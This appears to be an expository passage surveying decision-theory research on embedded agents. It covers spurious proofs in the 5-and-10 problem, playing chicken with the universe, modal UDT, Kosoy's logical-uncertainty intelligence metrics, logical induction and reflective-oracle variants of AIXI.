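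Let X be the statement "agent(Q()) = 5 implies world() = 5, and agent(Q()) ≠ 5 implies world() ≤ 5". Q searches all possible proofs until it finds one of X. Q and X refer to each other by quining. If X is provable, Q finds the proof, and the agent confirms that it is valid and returns 5. The world then returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is true because its assumption is false. So if X is provable, X is true. Since this reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, Löb's theorem implies that X is provable. Q therefore finds its proof, and the agent gets 5 dollars instead of 10.

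The agent has checked the proof correctly, and the proof contains no error. Slepnev concludes that it isn't enough for an agent's source of mathematical beliefs to return only valid arguments, because valid arguments can lead the agent to arbitrary actions. The same problem affects Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine, which could make the agent choose badly even if it never returned a falsehood.

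Nesov traced the failure to two features of the example: Q accepts only the spurious argument, and the agent acts on whatever Q finds. An ordinary proof search would accept the natural argument too. Because the agent will act on the result, rejecting all the good proofs is enough to make the bad argument provable, so the search finds it instead of running forever.

The example settled a question about games between programs that can read each other's source code. One participant had suspected that a program could include material that steers its opponent's proof search towards a spurious conclusion. This is possible if the opponent starts by checking any proof it is given. For an embedded agent, such a proof could be anywhere in the world program.

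A designer can also build a bad proof searcher by accident. Suppose the world runs a long calculation in line 3 before it returns 10. The natural proof that the 10 is better becomes longer because it has to deal with this calculation, while the spurious proof for the 5 can ignore line 3 and stays about the same length. If the designer has the search begin with actions that are likely to have short proofs, which seems harmless, the agent may take the 5. If the world instead returns 0 after the calculation, the agent may correctly take the 5, but because of the spurious proof.

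### Playing chicken with the universe

Nesov found a rule that prevents the agent from knowing its own action in advance. If the agent finds a proof that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. With a halting oracle and a formal system S, such as Peano arithmetic, the agent works as follows:

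1. For each action a, it asks whether S proves agent() ≠ a. If so, it returns a.
2. For each action a, it looks for a payoff u such that S proves "agent() = a implies world() = u". If some action has no such payoff, the agent stops with an error.
3. It returns the action with the highest payoff.

In the 5-and-10 problem, S proves from the text of world() that taking the 10 yields 10. If S also proved that taking the 10 yields 0, it would prove agent() ≠ 10, since the two payoffs contradict each other. Step 1 would then make the agent take an action that S had proved it wouldn't take. This is impossible if S is *sound*, meaning that everything it proves is true. A sound S therefore proves only the natural payoff for each note, and the agent takes the 10. The same argument shows that the agent takes only the second box in Newcomb's problem and cooperates with an identical copy in the prisoner's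 dilemma.

S itself can't complete this argument. If S could prove that the agent takes the 10, it could also prove that the agent doesn't take the 5, and step 1 would make the agent take the 5. We can predict the agent's choice only because we assume that S is sound, which S can't prove.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* derives a definition of optimality from this. The agent always returns the action that S proves best, if there is one. The world is still deterministic and the agent is still part of it, but S is too weak to derive the agent's action. No physical agent can use this algorithm, because it needs a halting oracle.

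The algorithm also needs every action to have a provable payoff, which may not be the case in games between players with different payoffs or different code. A commenter suggested treating an unprovable payoff as 0. Slepnev agreed that the agent would then return something, but didn't want to call its choice optimal.

Benson-Tilsen showed that agents of his type can't avoid playing chicken. An agent that tries an infinite payoff first for every action records infinity for any action it provably won't take, and so takes such an action. This has the same effect as step 1. He proved that the only search orders that guarantee the best result are those that start with an infinite payoff or with the highest possible payoff, when there is one. The proof assumes that the payoff depends only on the action, and that arithmetic can prove the payoff of whichever action the agent takes. He later extended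 the result to every agent that learns about the world only by asking whether a given action provably leads to a given payoff, and that halts whatever answers it gets. Any such agent that does as well as possible in all simple worlds must play chicken against each of its actions. The extension doesn't cover worlds with several such agents, because it may be impossible to prove what the others will do.

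Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unappealing, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. An agent that could rewrite its code might delete the rule. The rule is also hard to adapt to an agent that assigns probabilities to its actions instead of proving things about them. The obvious counterpart is for the agent to take any action to which it assigns probability 0, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

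### Defending the first argument found

Another approach, proposed by one commenter, is to count an implication as spurious if its shortest proof refutes its assumption or proves its conclusion outright. Slepnev replied that he could make such a criterion fail, in the way that Löb's theorem makes possible, by adjusting the formal system to make certain proofs longer. Whether the agent acted correctly would then depend on the order in which it goes through the proofs.

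Slepnev and Nesov combined the comparison of lengths with playing chicken in an agent that needs neither an oracle nor a fixed limit:

1. It searches for proofs of "agent() = a implies world() = u" until it has at least one for every action a.
2. It sets L to the length of the longest proof found so far. It then goes through all proofs shorter than f(L) = 10^L. If one of them proves agent() ≠ a for some action a, it returns a.
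3. Otherwise, it returns the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

Suppose step 1 produces a spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem that taking the 10 yields 0. The proof must contain the statement it proves, which includes the code of world(), so L is probably greater than the length of that code. The natural proof that taking the 10 yields 10 isn't much longer than the code, so it is far shorter than 10^L. Combining the two proofs gives a short proof that agent() ≠ 10. Step 2 would find this proof and make the agent take the 10, which is impossible if the proof system is sound. Step 1 therefore can't have produced the spurious proof.

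A much smaller limit, such as L + 1, would exclude spurious arguments that include a proof of agent() ≠ a. But it would allow two conflicting arguments about an action, with proofs of length L and L + 10, for example, and such a small difference in length is a poor reason to prefer the first. With a limit of 10^L, any conflicting argument must be enormously longer than the one the agent acts on.

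The method fails if the natural proof is too long for step 2 to find. If the spurious proof has 1,000 characters, the agent is protected only if the natural proof has fewer than about 10^1,000 characters. The natural proof might be longer than that if the world carries out a long enough calculation before it pays the 10. Slepnev thought someone could probably construct a world where the agent fails this way, but he hadn't found one.

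This agent is computable but useless in practice. Even if L were only 10, step 2 would have to examine every proof shorter than ten billion characters. If some action has no provable payoff, step 1 never ends.

### Modal UDT

The third repair replaces programs with formulas simple enough for an algorithm to answer every question about what is provable. Provability logic adds the symbol □, which means "Peano arithmetic proves that", to the usual "and", "not" and "implies". Slepnev used it to reformulate the halting-oracle agent, and the result became known as *modal UDT*. The agent has one formula for each action, and the world has one for each outcome. Exactly one formula in each group is true. The agent's formulas may mention the world only after a □, so the agent can use what is provable about the world but can't run it. Given this restriction, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the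 two sets of formulas have a solution, unique up to provable equivalence.

Modal UDT goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it checks the actions in a fixed order and takes the first one that provably leads to that outcome. If it finds no action that provably leads to any outcome, it takes a default action.

We can solve small cases by hand by computing the truth values in levels, starting from level 0. At level n, "arithmetic proves φ" counts as true if φ is true at every level below n. No levels are below level 0, so everything counts as provable there, as it would if arithmetic were inconsistent. After a finite number of levels the values stop changing, and these final values are the correct ones. In the 5-and-10 problem, with the 5 first in the order of actions, the levels are as follows:

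| Level | Provable that the 5 yields 10? | Provable that the 10 yields 10? | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | yes | the 5 |
| 1 | no | yes | the 10 |
| 2 and above | no | yes | the 10 |

At level 0 the answer to the first question is yes, so the agent takes the 5 and receives 5 dollars. This counts as a counterexample at level 1, so the answer to the first question is now no. The answer to the second question is still yes, and the agent takes the 10 from then on.

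Modal UDT has no separate rule for playing chicken, but its search order has the same effect. If the agent could prove that it wouldn't take the 10, it could also prove that the 10 led to the best possible outcome. It would then take the 10, or another action with such a proof, at the start of its search.

An algorithm can decide whether any given formula is a theorem of provability logic. It may be impractically slow in the worst case, but researchers wrote a program that worked out what agents of this kind do against each other, and it was fast enough for their examples. However, this method only applies to worlds we can describe in provability logic. A program for a physical universe generally has no such description, and for arbitrary programs the questions are still undecidable.

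### Where modal UDT is optimal

Fallenstein proved that modal UDT is optimal in any *provably extensional* world if its proof system is strong enough for that world. A world is provably extensional if provability logic can prove that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every such world, there is a true statement that, if added to modal UDT's axioms, ensures that it gets the best outcome available to any agent.

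*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* compares modal UDT with any rival decision procedure that provability logic can express. In a provably extensional world, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival if it can prove which action the rival takes and which outcome results. It can then prove that the same action would give it the same outcome. Because it searches from the best outcome down, it stops either at this action and outcome or earlier, at a pair at least as good.

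A commenter added that we don't need a special axiom for every world, because a strong enough statement of consistency will do, such as "arithmetic is consistent" or "arithmetic together with the previous statement is consistent". The agent may need such a statement, for example, in a world that pays 10 dollars for action 1 if arithmetic is consistent, 10 dollars for action 2 if it isn't, and nothing otherwise. Using Peano arithmetic alone, modal UDT can't prove that action 1 pays, and the computation in levels shows that it takes action 2 and gets nothing. With the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, it takes action 1 and gets 10 dollars.

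No single version of modal UDT is optimal in every provably extensional world. For any decision procedure, we can build a world that computes what the procedure does there and gives the best outcome only to agents that do something else, so the procedure gets the second-best outcome. A version of modal UDT with stronger axioms can get the best outcome in that world, but we can build another such world for that version.

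The first condition excludes worlds whose outcome depends on what is provable about the agent, which is a natural way to represent a predictor. Patrick LaVictoire and Marcello Herreshoff found two such worlds in which no agent of this kind can succeed both times. An agent succeeds in the first world if arithmetic proves that it takes action a, and in the second if arithmetic proves that it takes action b. At level 0, everything counts as provable, so the agent can't tell the worlds apart and takes the same action in both. If this action is a, then "the agent takes b" is false at level 0 in the second world, so it isn't provable and the agent fails there. If the action is b, the agent fails in the first world for the same reason. Yet an agent that always takes a succeeds in the first world, and one that always takes b succeeds in the second.

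*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* examines a version of modal UDT that moves on to stronger proof systems during its search. In one world with a predictor, even this version does worse than an agent that always takes the same action.

### Objections to playing chicken

*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule misses contradictions that arise from events correlated with the action. For example, an agent might always picture the number it is about to choose, and no other. From scans of its brain, we might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will choose 5. If we then assumed that it chooses 10, we could also prove that it will not picture a 5. From this contradiction, we could derive any payoff for choosing 10. The article makes the same argument with a perfect predictor in place of the mental picture.

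This isn't a problem for the halting-oracle agent. If S proves that the agent pictures only a 5, and that choosing 10 would make it picture a 10, then S also proves that the agent doesn't choose 10. In step 1, the agent checks for a proof of any kind that it doesn't choose 10, so it would find this one and choose 10. That would make the proved statement false, so a sound S can't prove both statements about the picture. The problem does arise for an agent that only checks for some direct kinds of proof about its action.

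The article's more general criticism is that the rule excludes one kind of contradiction but doesn't define what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Fallenstein constructed a case in which this causes a loss. Taking the 5 always yields 5. Taking the 10 yields 10, unless arithmetic proves that the agent doesn't take it, in which case it yields 0. An agent that simply takes the 10 gets 10 dollars, because arithmetic can't prove the false statement that it doesn't. Modal UDT takes the 5:

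| Level | Provable that the agent doesn't take the 10? | Agent takes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | the 5 | 5 |
| 1 | yes | the 10 | 0 |
| 2 and above | no | the 5 | 5 |

The agent takes the 10 only at level 1, where it plays chicken because it can "prove" that it won't take the 10. The payoff is then 0, so arithmetic proves that taking the 10 yields 0. The agent can prove exactly one payoff for each action and can't refute either action, so it has no sign that anything is wrong. Adding consistency axioms to its proof system doesn't help, because that only moves the same pattern to higher levels.

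### Provable dependence and the location of the agent

Playing chicken does remove one kind of spurious match. Suppose a world program returns 7 without running anything. An agent with a spurious proof that taking the 10 makes this program return 0 would wrongly conclude that the program depends on its choice. The halting-oracle agent never has such a proof, because S also proves that the program returns 7 whatever the agent does.

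Nesov at first hoped that the rule might also provide a general way to construct the worlds in which the agent acts differently, because it forces S to have a consistent set of consequences for every action. He then noticed that we could get much the same result by replacing the agent, everywhere in the world, with an equivalent one that S can't analyse. But we would first have to find all the places where the world runs the agent.

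A proposal to use random actions has a similar problem. If the agent has a tiny chance of taking any action, "agent() = 10" is never certainly false, so the agent can consider what happens when it is true. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent nearly always takes one box, and the copy in the predictor deviates independently of the copy that makes the choice. When the choosing copy happens to take both boxes, the predictor has almost certainly predicted one box, so the payoff is $1,001,000 and the agent would conclude that it should take both. The method works only if the copies deviate together, and Slepnev objected that arranging this amounts to telling the agent where all its copies are.

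Playing chicken can even create a provable dependence on an agent that isn't there. Consider a world that asks a halting oracle whether a search for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic ever halts, and returns 0 if it does and 10 if it doesn't. This world neither runs nor predicts the agent, and since arithmetic is consistent, it returns 10. Suppose the agent also cares about a second world, which does run it and returns 5 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Its utility is the sum of the two results. If the agent uses Peano arithmetic as S and checks action 1 first in step 1, the levels are as follows:

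| Level | Agent's action | World without the agent | World with the agent | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 and above | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent takes action 1 only at level 0, where arithmetic counts as inconsistent. It can therefore prove that action 1 leads to a sum of 5 and action 2 to a sum of 10. It takes action 2, although action 1 would have produced a sum of 15. The agent gives up 5 dollars in the world that runs it in order to influence a world that doesn't. If we add the axiom that arithmetic is consistent, the agent chooses correctly, but a world that tests the consistency of the stronger system misleads it again.

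Provable dependence correctly identifies whether a world runs the agent when the agent can derive the payoff of every action from the text of the world, without using facts about how its own search will turn out. In other worlds, the test can fail. The agent may be present but unable to prove any dependence, or it may prove a dependence that exists only because of how it searches.

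## Dependence by degrees: conditional probabilities for mathematical facts

An agent may have good reason to think that the world depends on its output even when it can't prove this. A programmer who has seen two sorting programs agree on a thousand random lists will expect them to agree on the next one without comparing their code. If a world program computes a physical universe, an agent may be able to get only this kind of evidence, because a proof could need a line for every step of physics up to the decision. Instead of looking for a proof, the agent could assign a probability to "the world returns 10" on the assumption that "the agent takes the 10". The agent would then count as present in a world program to the degree that such conditional probabilities vary with the assumed output.

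The ordinary rules of probability give every theorem a probability of 1. If a program halts, the statement of what it returns is a theorem, so the agent's actual output would have probability 1 and every other output probability 0. Probabilities conditional on those other outputs would then be undefined. To condition on them, the agent needs the probabilities of a reasoner who has not yet worked out everything that follows from its axioms.

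### Coin tosses without short contradictions

Benja Fallenstein proposed a distribution of this kind, and Kosoy built on it in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* (2014). We toss a fair coin for every sentence of a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, and mark the sentence true on heads and false on tails. If the result contains a contradiction of at most D symbols, we toss all the coins again, and we repeat this until no such contradiction is left. The probability P_D(s) is the chance that sentence s ends up true. In other words,

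P_D(s) = (number of D-consistent assignments in which s is true) / (number of all D-consistent assignments),

where an assignment gives each sentence a truth value and is D-consistent if it has no contradiction of length D or less. Only finitely many sentences are short enough to matter, so both numbers are finite once we ignore the rest.

Kosoy calls D the *depth of analysis*. At depth D, every sentence with more than D symbols has probability 1/2, so at depth 0 every sentence does. Once D is large enough to cover a proof of s, every remaining assignment makes s true, so P_D(s) = 1. Similarly, once D is large enough to cover a proof of "not s", P_D(s) = 0.

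For a number X between 0 and 1, Kosoy defines an expected value from the binary digits:

E_D(X) = Σ 2^(−k) · P_D("the k-th binary digit of X is 1"), summed over all k.

A commenter asked why she didn't average over the possible values of X. She replied that for a long fraction x, the sentence "X = x" is also long, so it has probability 1/2. There are infinitely many such fractions, so the sum would be infinite.

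An algorithm can in principle compute these probabilities for any given D, but the computation quickly becomes infeasible. An alphabet of 20 symbols has about 10^13 strings of length 10. If only one in a thousand is a sentence, the number of assignments to check has about three billion digits.

### The value of an action at limited depth

Let A be a decision algorithm, c one of its possible outputs, and U a utility between 0 and 1 that the formal system can define, such as the rescaled output of a world program. Kosoy defines the value of c as

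V_D(c, A; U) = E_D(U | "A produces c").

To compute it, we keep only the D-consistent assignments in which "A produces c" is true. Suppose the world yields a utility U of 1/4 (0.01 in binary) if A produces 0 and 3/4 (0.11 in binary) if A produces 1. If we assume for simplicity that U has only two binary digits, we need only four sentences: "A produces 0", "A produces 1", "the first digit of U is 1" and "the second digit of U is 1".

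| Depth of analysis | Assignments left | Value of 0 | Value of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| too small for any proof | 16 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| covers what each output yields | 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| covers the whole run of A | 1 | undefined | 3/4 |

In the second row, short proofs establish that A produces exactly one of the two outputs and what each would yield. Two assignments remain, one pairing output 0 with the digits 01 and the other pairing output 1 with the digits 11. If A maximises utility, it produces 1, but a proof of this must follow A's run and is therefore much longer. When D is large enough to include that proof, "A produces 0" has probability 0, and computing its value would require dividing by zero. The full system contains many other sentences, which can change the probability of each output but not the values in the second row, because every remaining assignment must be consistent with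 the short proofs.

Kosoy therefore evaluates each output at the greatest depth where its probability is still positive. A's actual output has no such depth, so she takes the limit as D grows. This gives 1/4 and 3/4 in the example. She also gets the natural payoffs in a simple model of Newcomb's problem, because the payoffs follow from the agent's choice at a low depth, while determining the choice itself takes a very high depth.

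The limit on depth partly replaces playing chicken with the universe. Suppose the formal system has both a natural proof that output 0 yields 1/4 and a spurious proof that it yields 0. At a depth that covers both proofs, no remaining assignment can make "A produces 0" true, so Kosoy's rule stops at a smaller depth. The rule fails if the world runs a long calculation before producing the payoff. "A produces 0" may then be refutable at a depth too small to prove the payoff, and the value the rule gives to output 0 depends largely on the coins. The rule could, for instance, value an output that would yield 0.9 at about 0.5 and choose one that provably yields 0.6 instead.

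Kosoy had already looked for a suitable stopping point in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, where she limited running time instead of the length of contradictions. She compared the best estimate of utility that can be computed in time T with and without being told which program the agent runs. This information is useless if T is too short to process anything or long enough to work out the program anyway. She chose the T at which the information makes the most difference.

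### Kosoy's first metric

Kosoy used these values to score agents. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had defined an agent's intelligence as its expected utility over all environments, weighted by the universal prior. AIXI has the highest possible score on their measure. The measure assumes that an agent interacts with its environment through fixed channels, but Kosoy wanted a score for a program running on a machine that is part of the universe.

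The designer first supplies an *innate model* N, a description of the universe that includes the agent. N might describe a universal Turing machine with sensory registers, requiring the machine to obey its rules but leaving open what appears in the registers. N could also describe a cellular automaton in which certain cells make up the agent. A hypothesis H is a program that computes the universe's history as a sequence of numbers, Y(H), in the format that N prescribes. Its weight is

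QS(H) = 2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t)).

L(H) is the length of H in bits, and t(H) is the number of steps for which H agrees with N. The constant t represents how long the designer expects N to hold. If t is 1,000, the second factor is about 0.001 for a hypothesis that breaks N's rules after one step, 0.63 for one that breaks them after 1,000 steps, and 1 for one that never does. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. Kosoy includes N because programming a machine requires at least a guess about how it works.

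The designer also supplies a utility function U on histories and a decoding Q, which reads the agent's program off the machine, for example from its memory at time 0. The score of a program q is

I(q) = E_QS[ E_max( U(Y(H)) | "Q(Y(H)) = q" ) ].

The inner part is the expected utility under one hypothesis H, assuming that q is the program on the machine, computed at the greatest depth at which that assumption isn't refuted. The outer part averages the result over all hypotheses. Kosoy interprets the score as the value of a decision about what to program into one's robot.

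Kosoy did not use the ordinary expected utility given that the machine holds q, because that would credit a program for the universes in which it tends to occur. Suppose two hypotheses are equally probable, and the program has no effect in either. In one, the utility is 0.9 and the machine holds program p. In the other, the utility is 0.1 and the machine holds program r. Ordinary conditioning gives p a score of 0.9 and r a score of 0.1, but if short proofs establish the two utilities, Kosoy's formula gives both programs 0.5. In her earlier article, she also considered replacing the program by "divine intervention" regardless of what came before. This has the opposite fault. If someone in Newcomb's problem has already predicted the agent and filled the boxes, the intervention doesn't change what is in them, so the score favours agents that take both.

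### What the innate model settles in advance

N and Q already contain much of the answer to the location question as assumptions. The designer specifies what kind of machine runs the agent, which parts of the history describe the machine, and where the machine stores the program. The only remaining test is how long each hypothesis conforms to this description.

A commenter objected that the test depends on N's format. If N describes classical particles by their coordinates, a quantum-mechanical universe has a different kind of state, so it would diverge from N immediately, even if it contains the agent. Kosoy answered that Y is the projection of the universe onto N's terms, not the universe itself. A hypothesis can combine quantum mechanics with the theory of how classical behaviour emerges from it to output a classical history. L(H) then includes both the laws and the translation. This amounts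 to penalizing a hypothesis for the complexity of its decoding map, except that the designer has already decided what the map must output.

The same commenter asked how the agent would reject a universe that counts 1, 2, 3, ... if its first number agrees with N. Kosoy replied that a large enough t suppresses every hypothesis that agrees with N only briefly. That t can be enormous. If the counting program has 10 bits and the true hypothesis has 1,000 and always agrees with N, their weights are equal at about t = 2^990. With such a t, a 1,000-bit hypothesis in which the machine breaks after 2^60 steps (about 36 years at a billion steps per second) has 2^930 times less weight than one in which it never breaks. The agent would therefore treat its machine as practically indestructible unless N allows for the machine's destruction. Kosoy recommends allowing for it, but this leaves undefined what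 the agent should expect to sense afterwards.

She suspected that above some critical value of t, an agent trusts its own machinery enough to accumulate knowledge. But she found the dependence on t unsatisfactory, because an agent that discovered a small, early violation of N would lose its grounds for trusting its own mind. For example, N might describe the agent as a human brain down to the level of particle physics, and the agent might find out that it is a simulation accurate only to the level of molecules. The metric also handles counterfactual mugging badly if the agent doesn't exist in one of the two worlds, because a simple N assumes that the agent exists.

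### An ideal machine and a real universe

Two weeks later, Kosoy replaced the metric with a second version that uses two universes. The ideal universe X contains a machine that nothing can damage. The real universe Y may contain imperfect copies of the machine, several of them, or none. If T is a program that computes X and W is a program that computes Y, the score of q is

I(q) = E_T[ E_W[ E_L( U(Y(W)) | Q(X(T)) = q ) ] | N ].

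Both programs come from the universal prior, but N restricts only T. The decoding Q also applies only to the ideal universe. For each pair, we assume that the ideal machine holds q and ask what this implies about the utility of the real universe. The only link between the two universes is E_L, an expected value over logical uncertainty. There is no parameter t, and the agent never updates the distribution over W. Kosoy remarks in *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* that conditional expectations over mathematical facts make such updating unnecessary in UDT.

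Suppose T describes a calculation that decides which program to install on the ideal machine. If a factory in the real universe performs the same calculation and installs the result in a robot, then assuming that the ideal machine holds q implies that the robot also runs q, so the real utility depends on q. If nothing in Y is connected with the calculation, the assumption should make no difference, and that universe adds the same amount to every program's score. N therefore still defines the agent, but it no longer specifies where the agent is in the real universe.

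For E_L, Kosoy used a method that Slepnev described in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), drawing on work with Christiano. We generate strings of bits at random and keep those that are valid proofs of statements of the right form. To find the probability that a certain digit of the utility is 1, we compare how often the random proofs derive "the digit is 1" from the assumption and how often they derive "the digit is 0". Suppose the shortest proof for 1 has 300 bits, the shortest for 0 has 310, and the others are long enough to ignore. The probability of a 1 is then

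2^(−300) / (2^(−300) + 2^(−310)) = 1,024/1,025.

If both proofs were 1,000 bits longer, the result would be the same. Slepnev wanted this property because, when the problem is complicated, every relevant proof may be long. If the axioms are consistent and the assumption is true, all the proofs agree. Sampling finitely many proofs is enough to approximate the probability to any desired precision.

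The method works only if the natural proof is short compared with any refutation of the assumption. Suppose a 250-bit proof shows that the ideal machine does not hold q. Ten more bits might be enough to derive "the digit is 1" from the contradiction, and a different ten bits would derive "the digit is 0". These two 260-bit proofs far outweigh the 300-bit natural proof, so the probability is almost exactly 1/2 and the dependence disappears. For a detailed physical universe, the natural proof is likely to be very long. The refutation must be even longer for the method to work, which requires T's calculation to be hard to predict.

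The second version also requires a utility function that applies to every sequence. Kosoy's example is an agent that cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. She fixes a way of reading any sequence as a grid of live and dead cells, evaluates the cells that follow the game's rules, and treats the others separately. So the utility function still needs a decoding map, although locating the agent doesn't require one.

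Kosoy wrote a third version to fix a further problem. A universal prior can give a high probability to a universe inhabited by "Snarks", creatures that produce a huge amount of utility when they see a robot whose code is all zeros and eat any other robot. Under such a prior, the string of zeros counts as the most intelligent program. The third version instead scores a "child" program, which has no output channel and only prepares a program for an "adult" machine to receive later. The formula supposes that the adult machine gets whatever program the child would have prepared, without supposing that any machine holds the child's code. The Snarks therefore can't reward the child's code itself, although they can still reward the program it prepares.

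### Whether the probabilities converge

Fallenstein's distribution settles every sentence that the formal system can prove or refute, but it may never settle the others. A participant in the discussion of Kosoy's first metric argued that their probabilities keep changing as D grows. Suppose an undecidable sentence X has probability 1/2. Let Z be a long sentence that has not yet occurred in any contradiction. When D becomes large enough, we must discard the assignments in which Z, "Z implies X" and "not X" are all true. A quarter of the assignments with "not X" meet this condition. The probability of "not X" falls from 4/8 to 3/8 before rescaling, so the new probability of X is

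(4/8) / (7/8) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

Infinitely many sentences can play the role of Z, so changes of this size could continue forever. Kosoy replied that the contradiction between X, Z and "Z implies not X" has an equal and opposite effect. If no axiom distinguishes X from its negation, the two effects should approximately cancel at each depth, leaving the probability of X near 1/2. Neither participant had a proof. Kosoy added that her metric doesn't need convergence for undecidable sentences if the utility function is computable.

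Another commenter described a procedure that does converge. It goes through the sentences in order of length and assigns each a truth value by coin toss. When it finds a contradiction, it reverses the value of the latest sentence involved. Every sentence eventually keeps one value, and the limit contains no contradiction. Slepnev and his colleagues had tried a similar construction that added one axiom at a time and checked for short contradictions. They found that both an axiom and its negation might be ruled out at some point. Repairing earlier choices might have made the probabilities oscillate, so they abandoned the idea.

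### True conditionals that mislead

Even convergent probabilities would not be enough, because an adviser who assigns high probabilities only to true statements can still mislead the agent. The adviser who claimed that action 1 yields 1, for example, told the truth but kept the agent from a payoff of 1,000. The commenter who described that adviser in the discussion of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* had once hoped that penalising false beliefs would prevent this. Slepnev concluded that a mathematical intuition module could be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", and that the distinction between truth and provability may be the heart of decision theory.

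Replacing implications with conditional probabilities solves only part of this problem. Suppose the adviser thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent will take action 1. The implication "if the agent takes action 1, the payoff is 1" then has a probability of at least 99%, whatever action 1 really yields, because the agent probably won't take it. The conditional probability depends only on how the adviser divides the 1% among the possible payoffs. But if the agent takes action 2, we never find out whether that division was right, so an adviser who puts the whole 1% on a payoff of 1 scores the same for accuracy as one who puts it on 1,000.

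### Logical induction

"Logical Induction", a 2016 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a computable method for assigning probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and improving them over time. The method works like a market in which each sentence has a contract that pays 1 dollar if the sentence is true, and the contract's price is the sentence's probability. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The prices therefore can't keep a pattern of errors that such a trader could detect, because the trader could exploit it indefinitely.

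The prices converge, and those of provable sentences converge to 1. A logical inductor can also learn patterns long before it could check the individual cases. If a long calculation outputs digits that look random to every efficient trader, and a tenth of them are sevens, the probability the inductor assigns to a seven approaches 1/10. An embedded agent can therefore learn from experience that two programs usually agree, as the programmer does with the sorting programs.

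An agent using this method doesn't learn what would follow from an action it never takes. Garrabrant shows this with the choice between 5 and 10 dollars in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). The agent takes the note with the higher expected payoff according to a logical inductor. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market and bets that taking the 5 yields 5 and that taking the 10 yields less, say 0. Each bet is void if the agent doesn't take that note. The agent takes the 5, so the trader is right about the 5, never loses money for being wrong about the 10, and can make the same bets in the next round.

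A commenter pointed out a remedy for this example. If the inductor respects the basic rules of logic and gives proved statements a probability of 1, the short proof that taking the 10 yields 10 prevents the false bet. But probabilities were meant to handle worlds where no such proof is available.

Another remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally picks an action pseudorandomly. This tests the bets on both notes, and the agent learns to take the 10 almost always. However, exploring can be disastrous when a single bad action does great harm. It can also hide a real dependence, as random actions do in Newcomb's problem when the copies deviate independently. Suppose the agent also receives 100 dollars times the probability that a predictor assigns to its taking the 5, and the predictor has the same beliefs as the agent. Neither can foresee when the agent will explore, so in those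 rounds the prediction doesn't depend on which note the agent takes, and the 10 always looks 5 dollars better. The agent learns to take the 10 and receives little more than 10 dollars per round, although an agent that nearly always took the 5 would receive almost 105. Exploration therefore produces a missed match when used as a location criterion.

Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns facts that the agent has already calculated. Suppose the agent knows a bit b and a powerful predictor doesn't. When b is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the 5 when b is 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1. But when b is 0, the agent's choice can't earn the reward in that round, so it takes the 10. UDT solves the ordinary version by choosing a policy using a prior that doesn't include the observation, but a logical inductor has no such prior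 to return to.

Benson-Tilsen explains in *Open problem* why it is hard to add one. Traders perform calculations and use the results in their bets, so the prices come to reflect mathematical facts without a separate updating step. Once the inductor has learned the result of a computation, including the agent's own output, there is no reasonable way to ask what it would have believed if the result had been different. Kosoy can choose a depth at which the output is still unknown, but a logical inductor has no such setting. Benson-Tilsen calls for a "thin" prior that contains a fixed set of mathematical facts and enough about the consequences of policies to choose between them. It should still be able to draw on further calculations when the agent conditions on their results. He leaves open how to construct this prior and whether there is a single best one.

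### Universal agents that predict themselves

Recent work on AIXI avoids probabilities for mathematical facts by letting the agent predict its own actions. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent called joint AIXI. AIXI's hypotheses are programs that receive its actions as input, whereas joint AIXI's hypotheses print the whole history, alternating actions and percepts (observations and rewards). Each action is then evidence about which program is printing the history. When the agent acts, programs that predicted the action gain weight, and so do their predictions about what comes next.

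Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent the agent from learning even the simplest environment. Suppose every percept is a copy of the preceding action, a 0 or a 1. For a certain uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictions never converge to this rule, and the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of percepts, given the actions, approaches 0. For AIXI, that probability always stays above some positive constant. Joint AIXI fails because some programs stop printing, which makes the probabilities of the next symbol add up to less than 1. If the agent rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, it learns to predict every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. It is an open question whether rescaling also works for environments with chance, though Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the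 damaging sequence of actions.

They assume the worst about the actions because joint AIXI is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so no hypothesis describes the agent correctly. *Reflective oracles* remove this difficulty. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs will output, even programs that consult the same oracle, and avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. An agent that uses one can be one of its own hypotheses. Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning an algorithm can approach their answers by revising its guesses, although it can't tell when a guess is final. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective oracles an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

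*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles in a theory of agents that predict one another. Each agent has a prior over universes that contain itself and its surroundings. It predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and treats each possible action as evidence about everything else. In a prisoner's dilemma with an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. The agent doesn't need the copy's source code or a proof that the two programs are equal.

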